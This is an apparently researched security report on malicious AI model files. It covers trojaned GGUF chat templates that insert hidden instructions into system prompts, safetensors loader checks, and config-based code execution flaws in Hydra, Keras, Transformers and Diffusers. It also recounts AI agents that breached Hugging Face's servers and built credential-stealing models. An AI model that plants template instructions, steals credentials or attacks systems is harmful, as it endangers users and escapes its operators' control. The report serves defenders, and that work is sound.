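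The dates further reduce the number of people at risk. The Mir2k models had 1,946 of the downloads and the timdedid models 482. By the scan on 26 November, all five models together had 1,502 downloads, so at least 1,020 of the Mir2k downloads had happened by then. The attacker did not change the templates until that day, so many of these earlier copies contain the trojan but no instruction to start it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) still recommends deleting them and checking the computer for traces of the trojan.

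#### What others confirmed

KIberblick queried Hugging Face's public interface on 29 November and found all five repositories disabled. According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), Hugging Face disabled them for breaching its content policy, and a separate check on 28 November found 2,807 downloads. Some of the later downloads may have come from people who had read about the attack. Disabling the repositories does not remove the files from computers that already have them.

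A copy of the timdedid model was also in Ollama's public library, where KIberblick found it still available on 29 November, with 173 downloads. KIberblick found that the copy's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, matched the one in Malspark's analysis. This proves that Ollama was distributing the same file, but not that Malspark had interpreted it correctly.

The takedown and the matching hash support Malspark's account. The size of the scan, the behaviour of the trojan and the history of the templates still rest on Malspark's work, which most other reports repeat. Local Model Watch labelled the whole story unconfirmed on 29 November because it had found no official statement from Hugging Face.

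### Comparing a template with the publisher's

The model's original developer usually publishes a template, so a user can compare it with the one in a downloaded GGUF file. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files, compares their hashes and, if they differ, lists the changed lines. A company can run it automatically before deploying a model. An attacker may disguise what the added lines do, but the comparison still shows them.

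The comparison also flags legitimate changes, such as volunteers' corrections to official templates and companies' added instructions or safety rules. In a test by Fogel and colleagues, a safety-oriented template combined with a similar system prompt increased refusals of malicious requests by 12.5% on average without causing the models to refuse harmless ones. A simple comparison would have flagged this template too. Because of such false alarms, the researchers consider the method impractical on a large scale.

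A team that uses ten models can easily handle a few false alarms by having someone read the changed lines. Even a hub may have less to review than it seems, because Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates in all the GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. A hub could review each template once and then flag only new ones, though somebody would still have to judge those.

The method misses an attack if the reference itself is malicious, or if the user compares the wrong version. Anyone who checked the Mir2k models before 26 November would have found nothing wrong with their templates. A user who then updated without checking again would have received the malicious version. Comparing templates also cannot detect a trojan elsewhere in the file.

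A template can change after the user has installed the model, and a check at download can't catch that change. In August 2026 the security company Oasis Security disclosed CVE-2026-65105, a flaw in NVIDIA's NemoClaw that made a local Ollama server reachable from outside. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* (Cross, 2026) explains that a malicious web page could use the flaw to rewrite an installed model's template. The new instructions would then affect every later conversation.

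A user can also override the embedded template with one they trust, using `--chat-template-file` in llama.cpp or the `TEMPLATE` setting in Ollama. They then don't have to judge the embedded template, but they do need to find one that suits the model.

### Looking for suspicious structure

A scanner can check a template without an original to compare it with. Fogel and colleagues suggest looking for templates that combine a loop over the messages, a condition that tests the user's text for a specific phrase, and an insertion into the system prompt that depends on that condition. Genuine templates contain each of these elements, but the combination is much rarer, especially if the inserted text contains web addresses or instructions for the model to keep something secret. They say such a scanner would have flagged both poisoned files in their evaluation.

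They designed those files themselves, so this is a weak test. The November attacks are a better one. The timdedid template has all three features, but the Mir2k template inserts its instruction every time, without a condition. BadTemplate has no condition in its program logic either. A scanner that flagged only templates with all three features would miss both, so it also has to check the content of the inserted text.

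That makes false alarms more likely, because a company's harmless system prompt is also an instruction to the model. Splunk found it difficult even to decide which templates count as concerning. An attacker who knows the scanner's rules can also disguise the trigger or spread the logic over several parts of the template without changing what it does.

Canary, which works in a similar way, reports no false positives among its 24 findings. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many malicious templates the scanner missed. Canary also reports 20 templates with code-execution attempts, which seems hard to reconcile with Malspark's total of five malicious models. The most likely explanation is that Malspark excluded security tests and research samples, which a scanner can't easily tell apart from real attacks.

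Malspark has published a scanner, gguf-radar, which checks the template and the bytes after the last tensor. KIberblick had not tested it and advises users to read its code and run it in isolation, since the project only appeared on 27 November. The scanner can flag suspicious content in a file, but a clean result doesn't establish that an unknown uploader is trustworthy.

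## What safetensors stores and how lazy loading works

A safetensors file holds tensors, a description of each one and, optionally, some text. It has no chat template, and its loader doesn't execute anything in the file. The loader also rejects any file with extra bytes after the last tensor, which is where the Mir2k account hid a trojan in its GGUF files. The remaining risks come mainly from the programs that call the loader and from changes to a file while a program is still reading it.

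### The layout of a small file

According to the specification in Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the first eight bytes of a safetensors file hold a whole number N, the next N bytes are a JSON header, and the rest is tensor data.

Suppose a file contains two tensors. `a` has four 32-bit numbers in two rows of two, and `b` has three 16-bit numbers. The header looks like this, without the line break:

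```
{"a":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]},
"b":{"dtype":"F16","shape":[3],"data_offsets":[16,22]}}
```

`a` takes up 4 × 4 = 16 bytes and `b` takes up 3 × 2 = 6. Each tensor's second offset is the position just after its last byte, so `a` runs from 0 to 16 and `b` from 16 to 22. The whole file is 8 + N + 22 bytes long, which comes to 142 bytes with this 112-character header.

The offsets are relative to the start of the tensor data, which begins at byte 120 of this file, so `b` is at bytes 136 to 142.

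The header may also have an entry named `__metadata__`, which maps names to text. The values can't be numbers, lists or nested structures. In the GPT-2 model on the hub, for example, this entry records that the `format` is `pt`, for PyTorch.

The format doesn't store strides, so a tensor's numbers must be stored contiguously, row by row. Two tensors in a PyTorch checkpoint can share the same block of numbers, but in a safetensors file each needs its own copy. This can take more space, but it means every byte of data belongs to exactly one tensor, which the loader can check with simple arithmetic.

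### What the loader checks

The version 0.7.0 source code (*tensor.rs* on docs.rs) shows what the loader checks before it gives a program access to any tensor. The examples in the table are changes to the 142-byte file above.

| Check | A change that fails it | What the check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The header is at most 100,000,000 bytes long | N is 5 billion | Using up memory on an enormous JSON text |
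| The header fits inside the file | N is 500 | Reading past the end of the file |
| The header is valid JSON, and its number types are on a fixed list | The type of `a` is `F33` | Guessing how to interpret the data |
| Each tensor starts where the previous one ends | `b` starts at 18, leaving a gap, or at 14, overlapping `a` | Data hidden in gaps, and small files that fill a large memory by listing the same bytes many times |
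| The multiplications that give a tensor's size don't overflow | One dimension of `a` is close to 2⁶⁴ | The false small sizes behind several of llama.cpp's flaws |
| That size equals the distance between the offsets | The shape of `b` is `[4]`, which needs 8 bytes | Reading another tensor's data as part of this one |
| The last tensor ends exactly where the file ends | Someone appends a ZIP archive, or cuts off two bytes | Undeclared data, and tensors with missing data |

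The loader sorts the tensors by offset before it checks for gaps, so the header can list them in any order. The parser is small, with fewer than 900 lines in its source file, excluding tests. By comparison, Hugging Face counts 210,000 lines in the library for HDF5, an older format that TensorFlow used for weights.

The safetensors loader doesn't check the values in a tensor. They may include infinities or "not a number" values, which can disrupt a program that doesn't expect them, and poisoned weights pass every check. The loader also doesn't verify that a tensor's bytes are really weights, so someone could store other data in the file by declaring it as a tensor. That tensor would appear in the header, though, where a defender can see that the model doesn't use it.

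Parsers may interpret the same header differently. The specification forbids duplicate names but warns that some parsers accept them. Python's built-in JSON parser keeps the last duplicate, while a popular Go parser keeps the first, so two programs might load different tensors from one file. The official loader also departs from the specification, which requires the header to begin with a brace. Version 0.7.0 doesn't enforce this, and the release notes in GitHub's *Bump safetensors from 0.7.0 to 0.8.0* (2026) state that the loader now deliberately accepts spaces before the brace. A stricter checking tool might reject such a file.

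### Reading one tensor at a time

The header lists the position of every tensor, so a program can use lazy loading, which means reading one tensor without reading the rest of the file. In Python, `safe_open` opens a file and reads its header. The program can then list the tensor names, call `get_tensor` to load a whole tensor, or call `get_slice` to load part of one.

In the example file, the first row of `a` is at data bytes 0 to 8, so a program that needs only that row can read one continuous stretch. The first column is at bytes 0 to 4 and 8 to 12, so the loader has to read it from two places.

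When a model is too large for one graphics processor, a program can divide each tensor among several and use slices to load only the part each one needs. Hugging Face reports that loading BLOOM, a large language model, onto eight processors took 45 seconds this way, compared with ten minutes for ordinary PyTorch weights.

Lazy loading also works over the internet. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* shows how to request the first eight bytes of a file on the hub, work out the header's length from them, and then request only the header. One entry in GPT-2's header describes 768 32-bit numbers between offsets 223,154,176 and 223,157,248. A program could fetch those 3,072 bytes without downloading the hundreds of megabytes around them. A defender can read the header in the same way to inspect a model's tensor names, shapes and metadata before downloading the model.

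By default, `safe_open` uses memory mapping for files on disk. The operating system makes the file appear as part of the program's memory, but reads each piece from the disk only when the program first uses it. The loader copies the header's contents into its own records and leaves the tensor data in the mapped file. Version 0.8.0 added an alternative called `pread`, which reads the requested bytes with an ordinary system call. Users select it with the `backend` option described in Hugging Face's *Numpy API*.

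A delay in using a mapped tensor can be a sign that it isn't fully loaded. In *Moving to CUDA after safe_open is slow*, francois-rozet reported that on some file systems, moving such tensors directly to a graphics processor took ten times as long as copying them into ordinary memory first and then moving them. The computer was probably still reading the data from disk during the move. Because of similar delays on network drives, the developer danhipke added an option to Diffusers, `disable_mmap`, that turns mapping off.

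### Can a file register a hook?

A safetensors file can't register a hook, which is a function that other code calls at a certain moment, such as after loading a tensor.

The safetensors header has no field for code that the loader would run. Each tensor's entry has a type, a shape and two offsets. The type must be one of 20 names in version 0.7.0, and the shape and offsets are whole numbers. The tensor's name is only a label for looking it up. The loader returns the text in `__metadata__` to the calling program on request and does nothing else with it. If someone added a field such as `on_load` to an entry, the loader would not act on it.

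Hugging Face deliberately left support for custom code out of safetensors. Its comparison of file formats has a column for "flexibility", meaning that a file can contain custom code that works without any further code from the user. This is the only feature in the comparison that safetensors lacks.

People who mention hooks in safetensors usually mean functions in the programs that use it. The caller of `safe_open` chooses a framework, such as PyTorch or NumPy, and a device, such as a graphics processor, and the file has no influence on either choice. The library then converts the file's bytes into that framework's tensors and places them on that device.

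Saving also involves custom functions, because a Rust program has to provide methods that return a tensor's type, shape and data. In one example in the source code, the data is copied from a graphics processor before it is returned. These methods put only numbers and labels in the file, not function names as pickle's `__reduce__` does.

The R version of the library comes closest to having a real hook. Since version 0.2.0, other R packages have been able to register their own framework and methods for building tensors, according to the release notes from mlverse (2026). A malicious package could register a harmful method, but the victim would have to install that package first, not just open a file.

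Text that is harmless on its own can still change what a program does if the calling library acts on it, as the NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple libraries did with names from metadata.

### If the file changes after the check

Suppose a company checks that a model's hash matches the publisher's and then opens the file from a shared drive. If someone replaces the file between those two steps, the company loads an unchecked model. This can happen with any format, but lazy loading gives an attacker more time because the program may keep reading the file long after opening it.

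The loader checks the header once, when it opens the file. If someone later overwrites the tensor values in a mapped file, the program may read the new ones. The shapes and offsets the loader recorded still fit the file, so no error occurs.

Rust normally prevents memory errors, but it can't control what other programs do to a file. The documentation on Searchfox for memmap2, a Rust library for mapping files, warns of undefined behaviour if anyone modifies a mapped file, meaning Rust no longer guarantees what the program will do. A comment in the source code of the Rust compiler, which also uses memmap2, notes that in practice most callers don't make sure the file stays the same.

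Memory mapping has already caused accidental problems for users. *Saving pretrained to same directory as load*, an April 2025 discussion on Hugging Face's forum, describes a user who loaded a model on Windows and then tried to save it to the same folder. Windows blocked the save because the program still had the old file mapped.

Other operating systems may let a program save over a model file that it still has mapped. Version 0.7.0 empties any existing file of the same name before saving a model, which could destroy data that the program is still reading. Version 0.8.0 instead writes to a temporary file and renames it when it is complete, in order to preserve the mapped file, according to the description of that change. If another program shortens a mapped file, the operating system may end the program that is reading it. The *mmap guard* documentation on docs.rs describes this limitation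 as inherent to memory mapping.

An attacker could wait for a hash check to pass and then swap the weights, though this attack seems to be undocumented. The attacker would need permission to change the file, and anyone with that access to a personal computer can usually do more damage in simpler ways. Shared storage is a more realistic target, because an account there may be able to change the models but not the programs that load them. Even then, the attacker would control only the weights and would need another flaw to run code.

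The `pread` option doesn't solve the problem because it also reads the data after the check. With `pread`, though, a shortened file should cause an ordinary error instead of a crash. It is safer to read the whole file into the program's own memory, check the hash of that copy, and load the tensors from it. This gives up lazy loading and can take much more memory. If that is impractical, an administrator can make the model files read-only for every account that doesn't need to change them.

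### The 2023 audit

Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI commissioned an outside review of safetensors before making it a default format. Two consultants from the security company Trail of Bits spent two person-weeks examining the library, from 20 to 24 March 2023. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports ten findings. It rates none as high severity, three as medium, three as low, three as informational and one as undetermined.

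One of the medium-severity findings was that the loader didn't compare the tensor offsets with the amount of data in the file. An attacker could therefore append a second file to create a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats. One program might then load a harmless safetensors model while another loaded a backdoored Keras model from the same file. The auditors built polyglots with four other formats and published their report as a PDF that is also a ZIP archive containing the four examples.

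Another medium-severity finding was that the loader, like llama.cpp, multiplied tensor dimensions without checking for overflow. If the Rust code then tried to read outside the data, it would stop with an error instead of corrupting memory. The auditors rated the library's arithmetic and data handling as weak and its memory safety as strong.

The third was that the developers' tests ran more than 87% of the lines in the main library, but few tests used invalid files, so the library's behaviour on malicious input was largely unknown.

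The finding of undetermined severity was in a script that converts PyTorch checkpoints to safetensors. The script opened the checkpoints with an unrestricted `torch.load`, so a malicious pickle could run code on the computer doing the conversion. The auditors didn't know whether Hugging Face used the script on its hub.

EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found no critical flaw leading to code execution, though it acknowledges that an audit can't prove the absence of flaws. That finding describes the loader fairly but leaves out the conversion script.

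When the auditors checked again on 26 April 2023, they counted nine of the ten findings as resolved. The developers had added the checks on file length and overflow, along with more tests. For three findings, they had only added a warning or an explanation. They made the conversion script require confirmation before running, and they documented ambiguities in the JSON header and the fact that tensors may contain infinities.

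The unresolved finding was that the loader accepts tensors with no elements. The developers had banned these tensors but later allowed them again because PyTorch and other libraries produce them in legitimate models.

Dahlgren and colleagues also recommended larger changes to the format: a fixed signature and a version number at the start of each file, and eventually a binary header in place of JSON. The current specification has none of these, so other parsers can still interpret unusual JSON differently.

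### Flaws reported since the audit

In June 2026 the security company Snyk listed no known vulnerabilities in the safetensors Python package, but the library's audit covered only the code as of March 2023. The developers have since added number types smaller than a byte, the `pread` option and direct loading on Apple computers. Version 0.8.0 fixed a slicing bug. When a program asked for every eighth column, some configurations ignored the "every eighth" part and returned the wrong data without raising an error.

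Other safetensors parsers may not make the same checks. *safetensors-cpp (syoyo) heap-buffer-overflow READ in csafetensors_get_tensor_data PoC*, a report on Hugging Face, describes a separate library whose C interface checks shapes against offsets only if the program calls an optional function. Without that call, a malicious file can make the program read outside the allocated buffer. The report found no programs that use this interface, and the flaw doesn't by itself allow code execution.

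Another post on Hugging Face, *Vulnerability Report*, argues that a header within the size limit can still overload a server if it lists 100,000 or more tensors. Entries like those in the example file take about 55 bytes each, so 100,000 of them make a header of about 5.5 megabytes, which JSON parsers usually handle in well under a second. A header close to the limit would take longer and use more memory. That could matter to a service that opens many files from strangers, but the danger seems small for anyone else.

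The flaw with the clearest effect on users was in Diffusers. A model split into several safetensors files comes with an index of which file holds each tensor. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-64045 · Hugging Face · Diffusers* (2026) explains that versions before 0.39.1 didn't check the paths in this index, so a malicious model could make Diffusers open safetensors files elsewhere on the victim's computer. The entry rates the severity at 4.3 out of 10. The safetensors loader itself worked correctly, opening the files at the paths Diffusers passed to it.

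On 8 April 2026 Hugging Face announced that safetensors had joined the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. The Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and the code repository, while Hugging Face's two main developers still run the project day to day. The file format didn't change. The developers are also working with the PyTorch team on using safetensors to save models in PyTorch itself. Mitchell (2026), in *PyTorch Foundation adds Safetensors for safer AI models*, quotes the developers as hoping for a safe format "everywhere by default". If PyTorch's save function adopted safetensors, fewer new checkpoints would contain a pickle, but existing ones would still need a restricted loader.

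## When configuration and metadata lead to code

The safetensors loader returns only tensors and text, so another library has to build the model. That library often takes the names of the Python classes to use from the model's configuration, which is usually a plain text file in JSON or YAML. Neither format can execute anything by itself, but if the library imports and calls whatever a name refers to, the person who wrote the configuration can make it run a function of their choice.

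### From a name to a function call

Suppose an image library offers several decoders, the parts that turn a model's output into a picture. Each model's `config.json` records which one it needs:

```
{"decoder": "imagelib.decoders.SmallDecoder", "arguments": {"layers": 12}}
```

The library splits the name at its last dot, imports the module `imagelib.decoders` and looks up the class `SmallDecoder` in it. It then calls the class with the argument `layers=12`, which creates a decoder object with 12 layers. The library can now copy the weights from the safetensors file into this object.

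Python calls functions the same way it calls classes, so if an attacker replaces the class name with the name of a function that runs system commands, and the layer count with a command, the library imports the function's module and runs the command. A pickle file does much the same with GLOBAL and REDUCE. Pickle allows this by design, whereas the developers of a library like this one usually meant to create objects only from their own classes.

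A safer library would keep a fixed table of permitted names, as llama.cpp does for architectures, and reject all others. But its developers would have to update the table for every new part, and users couldn't add their own classes. Research libraries have many interchangeable parts, which makes a general helper attractive.

### Three libraries that used Hydra

Hydra, a configuration library that Meta maintains, has a helper of this kind called `instantiate`. Its `_target_` field names the class to create or the function to call, and other fields supply the arguments. The NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple libraries in Unit 42's report used this helper.

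NVIDIA's NeMo stores a model as an archive containing a YAML configuration file and the weights, in either PyTorch's format or safetensors. By January 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 700 models in NeMo's format. NeMo passed the configuration to Hydra before setting up the model. This flaw, CVE-2025-23304, had probably existed since 2020, and NVIDIA fixed it in version 2.3.2.

Salesforce's Uni2TS, a library for forecasting models, loads weights only from safetensors files. The dangerous name was in the `config.json` beside them. Hugging Face's code for reading that file normally passes simple values to a fixed set of classes, but it also lets other libraries register functions that process particular values first. Uni2TS registered one that called Hydra. Salesforce added an allowlist in July 2025, and the flaw later received the identifier CVE-2026-22584.

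In FlexTok, an image library from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, a safetensors file could contain the name of the code to run. FlexTok could read its configuration from the `__metadata__` entry in the file's header, where every value has to be text. It converted that text into lists and other structures with a Python function that can't run code, then passed the result to Hydra, which can. The developers fixed this in June 2025 by adding an allowlist of classes.

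Hydra's developers responded by adding a warning to the documentation and creating a list of forbidden functions, although the list was not yet in a released version in January 2026. Hydra checks the name in the file against this list before importing anything. The check is weak because, as with some restricted pickle loaders, a file may reach a forbidden function through another module that has imported it. In the documentation, the developers warn users not to rely on the list alone.

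NeMo's fix avoids this problem. It first checks that the name begins with a permitted package, which limits what a file can make it import. It then imports the object and checks what it is and which module it really comes from. A name that starts with `nemo` but leads to Python's operating-system functions passes the first check but fails the second. NeMo also searches the configuration for names nested inside the arguments.

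In October 2025 Unit 42 counted more than a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, and almost 50 of them used Hydra in some way. Not all of them are vulnerable, since a program can safely use Hydra for settings its own developers wrote. NeMo has had at least one more flaw with a similar effect. Cherny (2026), in *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise*, reports that importing a malicious model could run an attacker's code without any warning (CVE-2025-33236).

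### JSON that acts as code in Keras and Skops

Keras and Skops have to turn names into Python objects because their files describe whole models. Both are meant to restrict which objects a file may name. Keras's safe mode, which is on by default, blocks Lambda layers because they can contain custom Python code. Skops lists any types that aren't already trusted, and the user must approve them before loading.

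Digregorio and colleagues got past these restrictions in six ways, one of which received two CVE numbers:

| Library and CVE | What went wrong | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, CVE-2025-1550 | The loader accepted an ordinary Python function in place of a layer | Version 3.9 imports only from a short list of trusted modules |
| Keras, CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906 | A Lambda layer could call Keras's own internal functions, including one that turns safe mode off | Keras accepts only types of object that it is meant to save, and blocks several internal functions |
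| Keras, CVE-2025-9905 | The loader silently ignored safe mode for files in the older HDF5 format | Version 3.11.3 applies safe mode to these files |
| Skops, CVE-2025-54413 | The loader checked an object's declared type but not which of its attributes the file requested | Version 0.12.0 checks the real type and shows the attribute to the user |
| Skops, CVE-2025-54412 | The loader checked a full name but used only part of it, so the user approved one function and Skops called another | Version 0.12.0 requires the full name to match the function |
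| Skops, CVE-2025-54886 | When creating a model's description page, Skops switched to a pickle-based loader if the file wasn't a ZIP archive | Version 0.13.0 does this only with the user's explicit permission |

Two of these flaws involved old pickle-based or similarly unrestricted loading code that the libraries had kept for compatibility. The other four were in the translation from JSON to Python objects and are better evidence that JSON can act as code. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on how much a format can express. ONNX, a format for exchanging models between frameworks, describes a model with a limited set of predefined operations. This gives an attacker much less to exploit, but many scikit-learn models can't be converted to ONNX.

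#### Is Keras's safe mode a security boundary?

When the researchers reported the HDF5 flaw, Google's open-source security team marked it "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". The team told them it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary, meaning a barrier Google promises to defend against attackers. It considered a truly safe mode impossible in Python and compared loading an untrusted model to running untrusted code.

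Google's security team added that it did not speak for the Keras developers, who might see the matter differently. The developers did see it differently, and they fixed the flaw. The two positions are compatible, because developers can fix each flaw they learn of without promising that there are no others.

Later flaws support Google's caution. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) describes a layer type in Keras 3.13.0 that loaded a separate TensorFlow model from a location named in the file, even in safe mode. The attacker's code then ran when the victim used the model. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12481* (2026) describes a check on Lambda layers in version 3.14.0 that treated "not set" as "switched off" if a program rebuilt a layer outside the usual loading function. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12484* (2026) records that a layer in version 3.15.0 could pass data to PyTorch's unrestricted pickle loader. The last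 two flaws are narrower because they affect only programs that call lower-level Keras functions on configurations from untrusted sources.

Users seem to trust Keras's safe mode more than Google does. Digregorio and colleagues asked 53 people with experience of loading or sharing models to rate, from 1 to 10, how comfortable they would be running short loading scripts. The average for Keras rose from 4.5 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on, and the number worried about code execution fell from 44 to 8. PyTorch's weights-only mode raised the average only from 5.9 to 7.0, even though it has the stricter allowlist. The sample was small and the researchers recruited it partly through social media, but the name "safe mode" may be giving people more confidence than the setting deserves.

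### `auto_map` and `trust_remote_code`

Some models need Python code that no installed library contains. Hugging Face's Transformers library has built-in classes for well-known architectures and normally selects one from the model type in `config.json`. The developers of a new architecture can instead put their own Python files in the model's repository and add an `auto_map` entry to the configuration:

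```
"auto_map": {"AutoModel": "modeling_example.ExampleModel"}
```

`AutoModel` is the general class that users call to load a model. This entry maps it to the class `ExampleModel` in the repository's file `modeling_example.py`. To use that class, Transformers has to import the file, which runs any code at its top level. This happens before the library reads any weights, so the code runs regardless of their format.

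The option `trust_remote_code` controls whether loading a model may run code from its repository. It is off by default, and a user who tries to load a model that needs it is asked to review the code and give permission. The user cannot give partial permission, so once the option is on, the repository's code runs with the same access to files and networks as the rest of the program.

The owner of a repository can also change the code after a user has reviewed it. Users can avoid this by specifying a fixed revision, which identifies one exact version of the repository. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes a related weakness in Transformers. In some cases, if the owner changed the repository just after the library had read the configuration, the library fetched the code from the newer version. It printed a warning but still ran the new code. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged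 the flaw.

### How Diffusers checked one thing and loaded another

Hugging Face's Diffusers library uses the same option for custom pipelines. A pipeline combines the models and other parts needed to generate an image, and its configuration can refer to Python code in the repository. Before version 0.38.0, one function downloaded the repository and checked whether it contained custom code that needed permission. Other functions then read the configuration again to determine which Python file to import, and imported it without repeating the check. An attacker could therefore run code without permission if the check found no custom code but the later functions still imported some.

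Zaban and Shani of the security company Zafran found two such cases. In CVE-2026-44827, the user had not asked for a custom pipeline, so the setting for its name was empty. The loading stage converted the empty value to text and searched for a Python file with that name. The checking stage did not do this, so it missed a file that the loading stage would run. The file could also supply a normal pipeline, so the victim would see the model work as expected.

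CVE-2026-45804 depends on timing, because Diffusers fetched the configuration in one request and the rest of the repository in another, taking the newest version each time. If an attacker changed the repository between the two requests, Diffusers checked the old configuration but loaded the new one. In Zaban and Shani's tests, the gap lasted about 0.3 seconds. An attacker would be very unlikely to time a change to match a chosen victim's download, but the owner of a popular repository could switch versions repeatedly and succeed against some of the people downloading it. The attack fails if the victim already has all the files.

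A GitHub user named Vancir reported three more cases, which share the number CVE-2026-44513. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) explains them:

- If the user took the model from one repository and the pipeline from another, Diffusers looked for custom code only in the model's repository.
- If the model was already on the user's disk and the pipeline came from the hub, Diffusers skipped the download function and the check inside it.
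- If a model on the disk included custom code for one of its parts, Diffusers skipped the check in the same way.

In the first two cases, the user has to choose the attacker's repository as the source of the pipeline. The third case is easier to fall for, because a cautious user may download a model to inspect it and then load the local copy.

Hugging Face fixed all five cases in version 0.38.0, released on 30 April 2026, six weeks after Zafran reported them. The check is now in the function that fetches every custom Python file for import, so it runs however the program reaches that function. Zafran published its research on 27 July. Users need version 0.39.1 or later, because a flaw in how Diffusers handles split safetensors models remained until that release.

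### One setting in a Transformers configuration

In June 2026 the security company Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers that let a `config.json` file run code even when `trust_remote_code` was off. Its *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* traces the flaw to a combination of three design decisions.

Transformers copied every field it didn't recognise from `config.json` into its configuration object, including fields with the same names as internal settings. One internal setting determined which software computed attention, the operation in which a language model relates the tokens in a text to each other. Transformers removed the public version of this setting when it read a file, but not the internal one.

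The third decision concerned kernels, small programs that speed up such operations on graphics processors. Since March 2025, Transformers has been able to download kernels from Hugging Face as Python packages. If the attention setting looked like a repository name, the library downloaded the package and imported it without the user's approval. An attacker could therefore publish a harmful package and name it in a model's configuration. When someone loaded the model, the package's code would run during the import, as with `auto_map`.

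The flaw, CVE-2026-4372, affected only computers with the optional `kernels` package installed. Pluto Security lists versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x as vulnerable, while OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0. The first range is more convincing because Pluto Security identifies the change that introduced the flaw in August 2025.

People and automated systems downloaded the vulnerable versions about 232 million times in the six months before the fix. `kernels` had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, so the larger figure greatly overstates how many installations were at risk. Pluto Security argues that the installations at risk were especially valuable, since companies that run models on graphics processors are the most likely to install `kernels`. Pluto Security proposed a severity score of 9.6, which Hugging Face lowered to 7.8.

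Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026, within ten days of the report, even though an automated system at the bug-reporting site huntr had wrongly closed the report as a duplicate. Transformers now ignores the internal attention setting and one similar setting in downloaded files. It also requires `trust_remote_code` for any kernel from outside Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto Security criticises the first change as a denylist, which covers only the settings developers have thought of. The second change protects better because it still applies if an attacker finds another way to name a kernel.

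The release notes mentioned a security problem only in a single line about kernels and gave no severity, so users had little reason to upgrade quickly. The CVE record appeared 81 days later. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

#### A file that gave itself permission

OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes a simpler mistake in Transformers 5.2.0. LightGlue, a model that matches points between images, contains a second model with its own configuration. When Transformers loaded the inner model, it took the value of `trust_remote_code` from the downloaded `config.json` instead of from the user. An attacker could set the value to true in that file and run their own code, even if the user had set `trust_remote_code` to false.

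A less direct flaw made Transformers download a Python file before asking for consent. CERT/CC warns that the file stays on the disk if the user refuses. A later load that the user trusts might run the file. CERT/CC knew of no patch when it published its note on 1 September 2026.

### An AI agent publishes malicious models

In July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on Hugging Face's servers, then stole credentials and reached several internal systems. Zaban and Shani recount that OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own models, which it was evaluating with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered public models. That attack exploited the software that processes datasets, but in November another AI agent tried to attack people who load models.

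The agent was built with ARTEX, a system for automated hacking. Ofonagoro's *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (2026) had reported earlier that month that criminals were already using ARTEX agents for such theft. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's investigation of the new case, which concluded with high confidence that the agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the models itself. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

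On 24 November the agent published a model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned, which had three ways to run code. Its `config.json` used `auto_map` to point to malicious Python files, two pickle files contained the same code, and the chat template was written to escape from the template engine. Default settings in current software block all three. Transformers prompts the user before running the Python files and renders templates in a sandbox, while PyTorch 2.6 and later reject the pickles. The attack could still work on a server that had `trust_remote_code` turned on or rendered templates without a sandbox.

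The code collected passwords and keys from the computer's environment settings, along with any credentials for Kubernetes, a system for running programs on groups of servers. It then uploaded them as a new file to the attacker's Hugging Face repository, using an access token included in the code. A company that watched for connections to unknown servers would have seen only traffic to Hugging Face, which a machine that loads models is expected to contact.

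Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine. The code published the agent's secrets, including its OpenAI key, its database password and its list of tasks. JFrog learned from these secrets that the agent was also running a phishing server.

The account then uploaded nine deliberately malformed repositories, apparently to study how a loader handled tokenizers. Five hours after the first model, it published mistral-7b-utterance, which had no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it, and it had no pickle for a scanner to find. The attack didn't need weights because the Python code runs before the library looks for them, so a victim would probably have seen loading fail only after the code had run. This version searched for the storage folders and database settings of what looked like one particular model-serving platform.

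Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no data from a real victim. The agent used familiar methods and exposed itself with its first test, so the case is poor evidence that AI agents are good at such attacks. It does show that an agent can adapt quickly, since in the second model the agent avoided the pickle files that scanners look for.

### The service that converted pickles to safetensors

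To encourage users to replace pickle files, Hugging Face offered an online service that converted them to safetensors. Anyone could enter the name of a public repository containing a PyTorch model. The service loaded the model, saved its weights in the new format and proposed the new file to the repository's owner through an official account, SFconvertbot.

HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed that the online conversion service ran the same script that the safetensors auditors had criticised in 2023 for loading pickle files without restrictions. The script showed its safety warning only when someone ran it from the command line, so the online service loaded every pickle file without a warning.

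HiddenLayer, a security company, submitted a model with added code to the live conversion service. The code ran, and the service proposed the converted file as usual. The researchers also got the service to contact their own server, which showed that an attacker could have sent data out. The converter kept SFconvertbot's access token in an environment variable, where any code in the same container could read it. With that token, an attacker could have proposed changes to any public repository from the official account.

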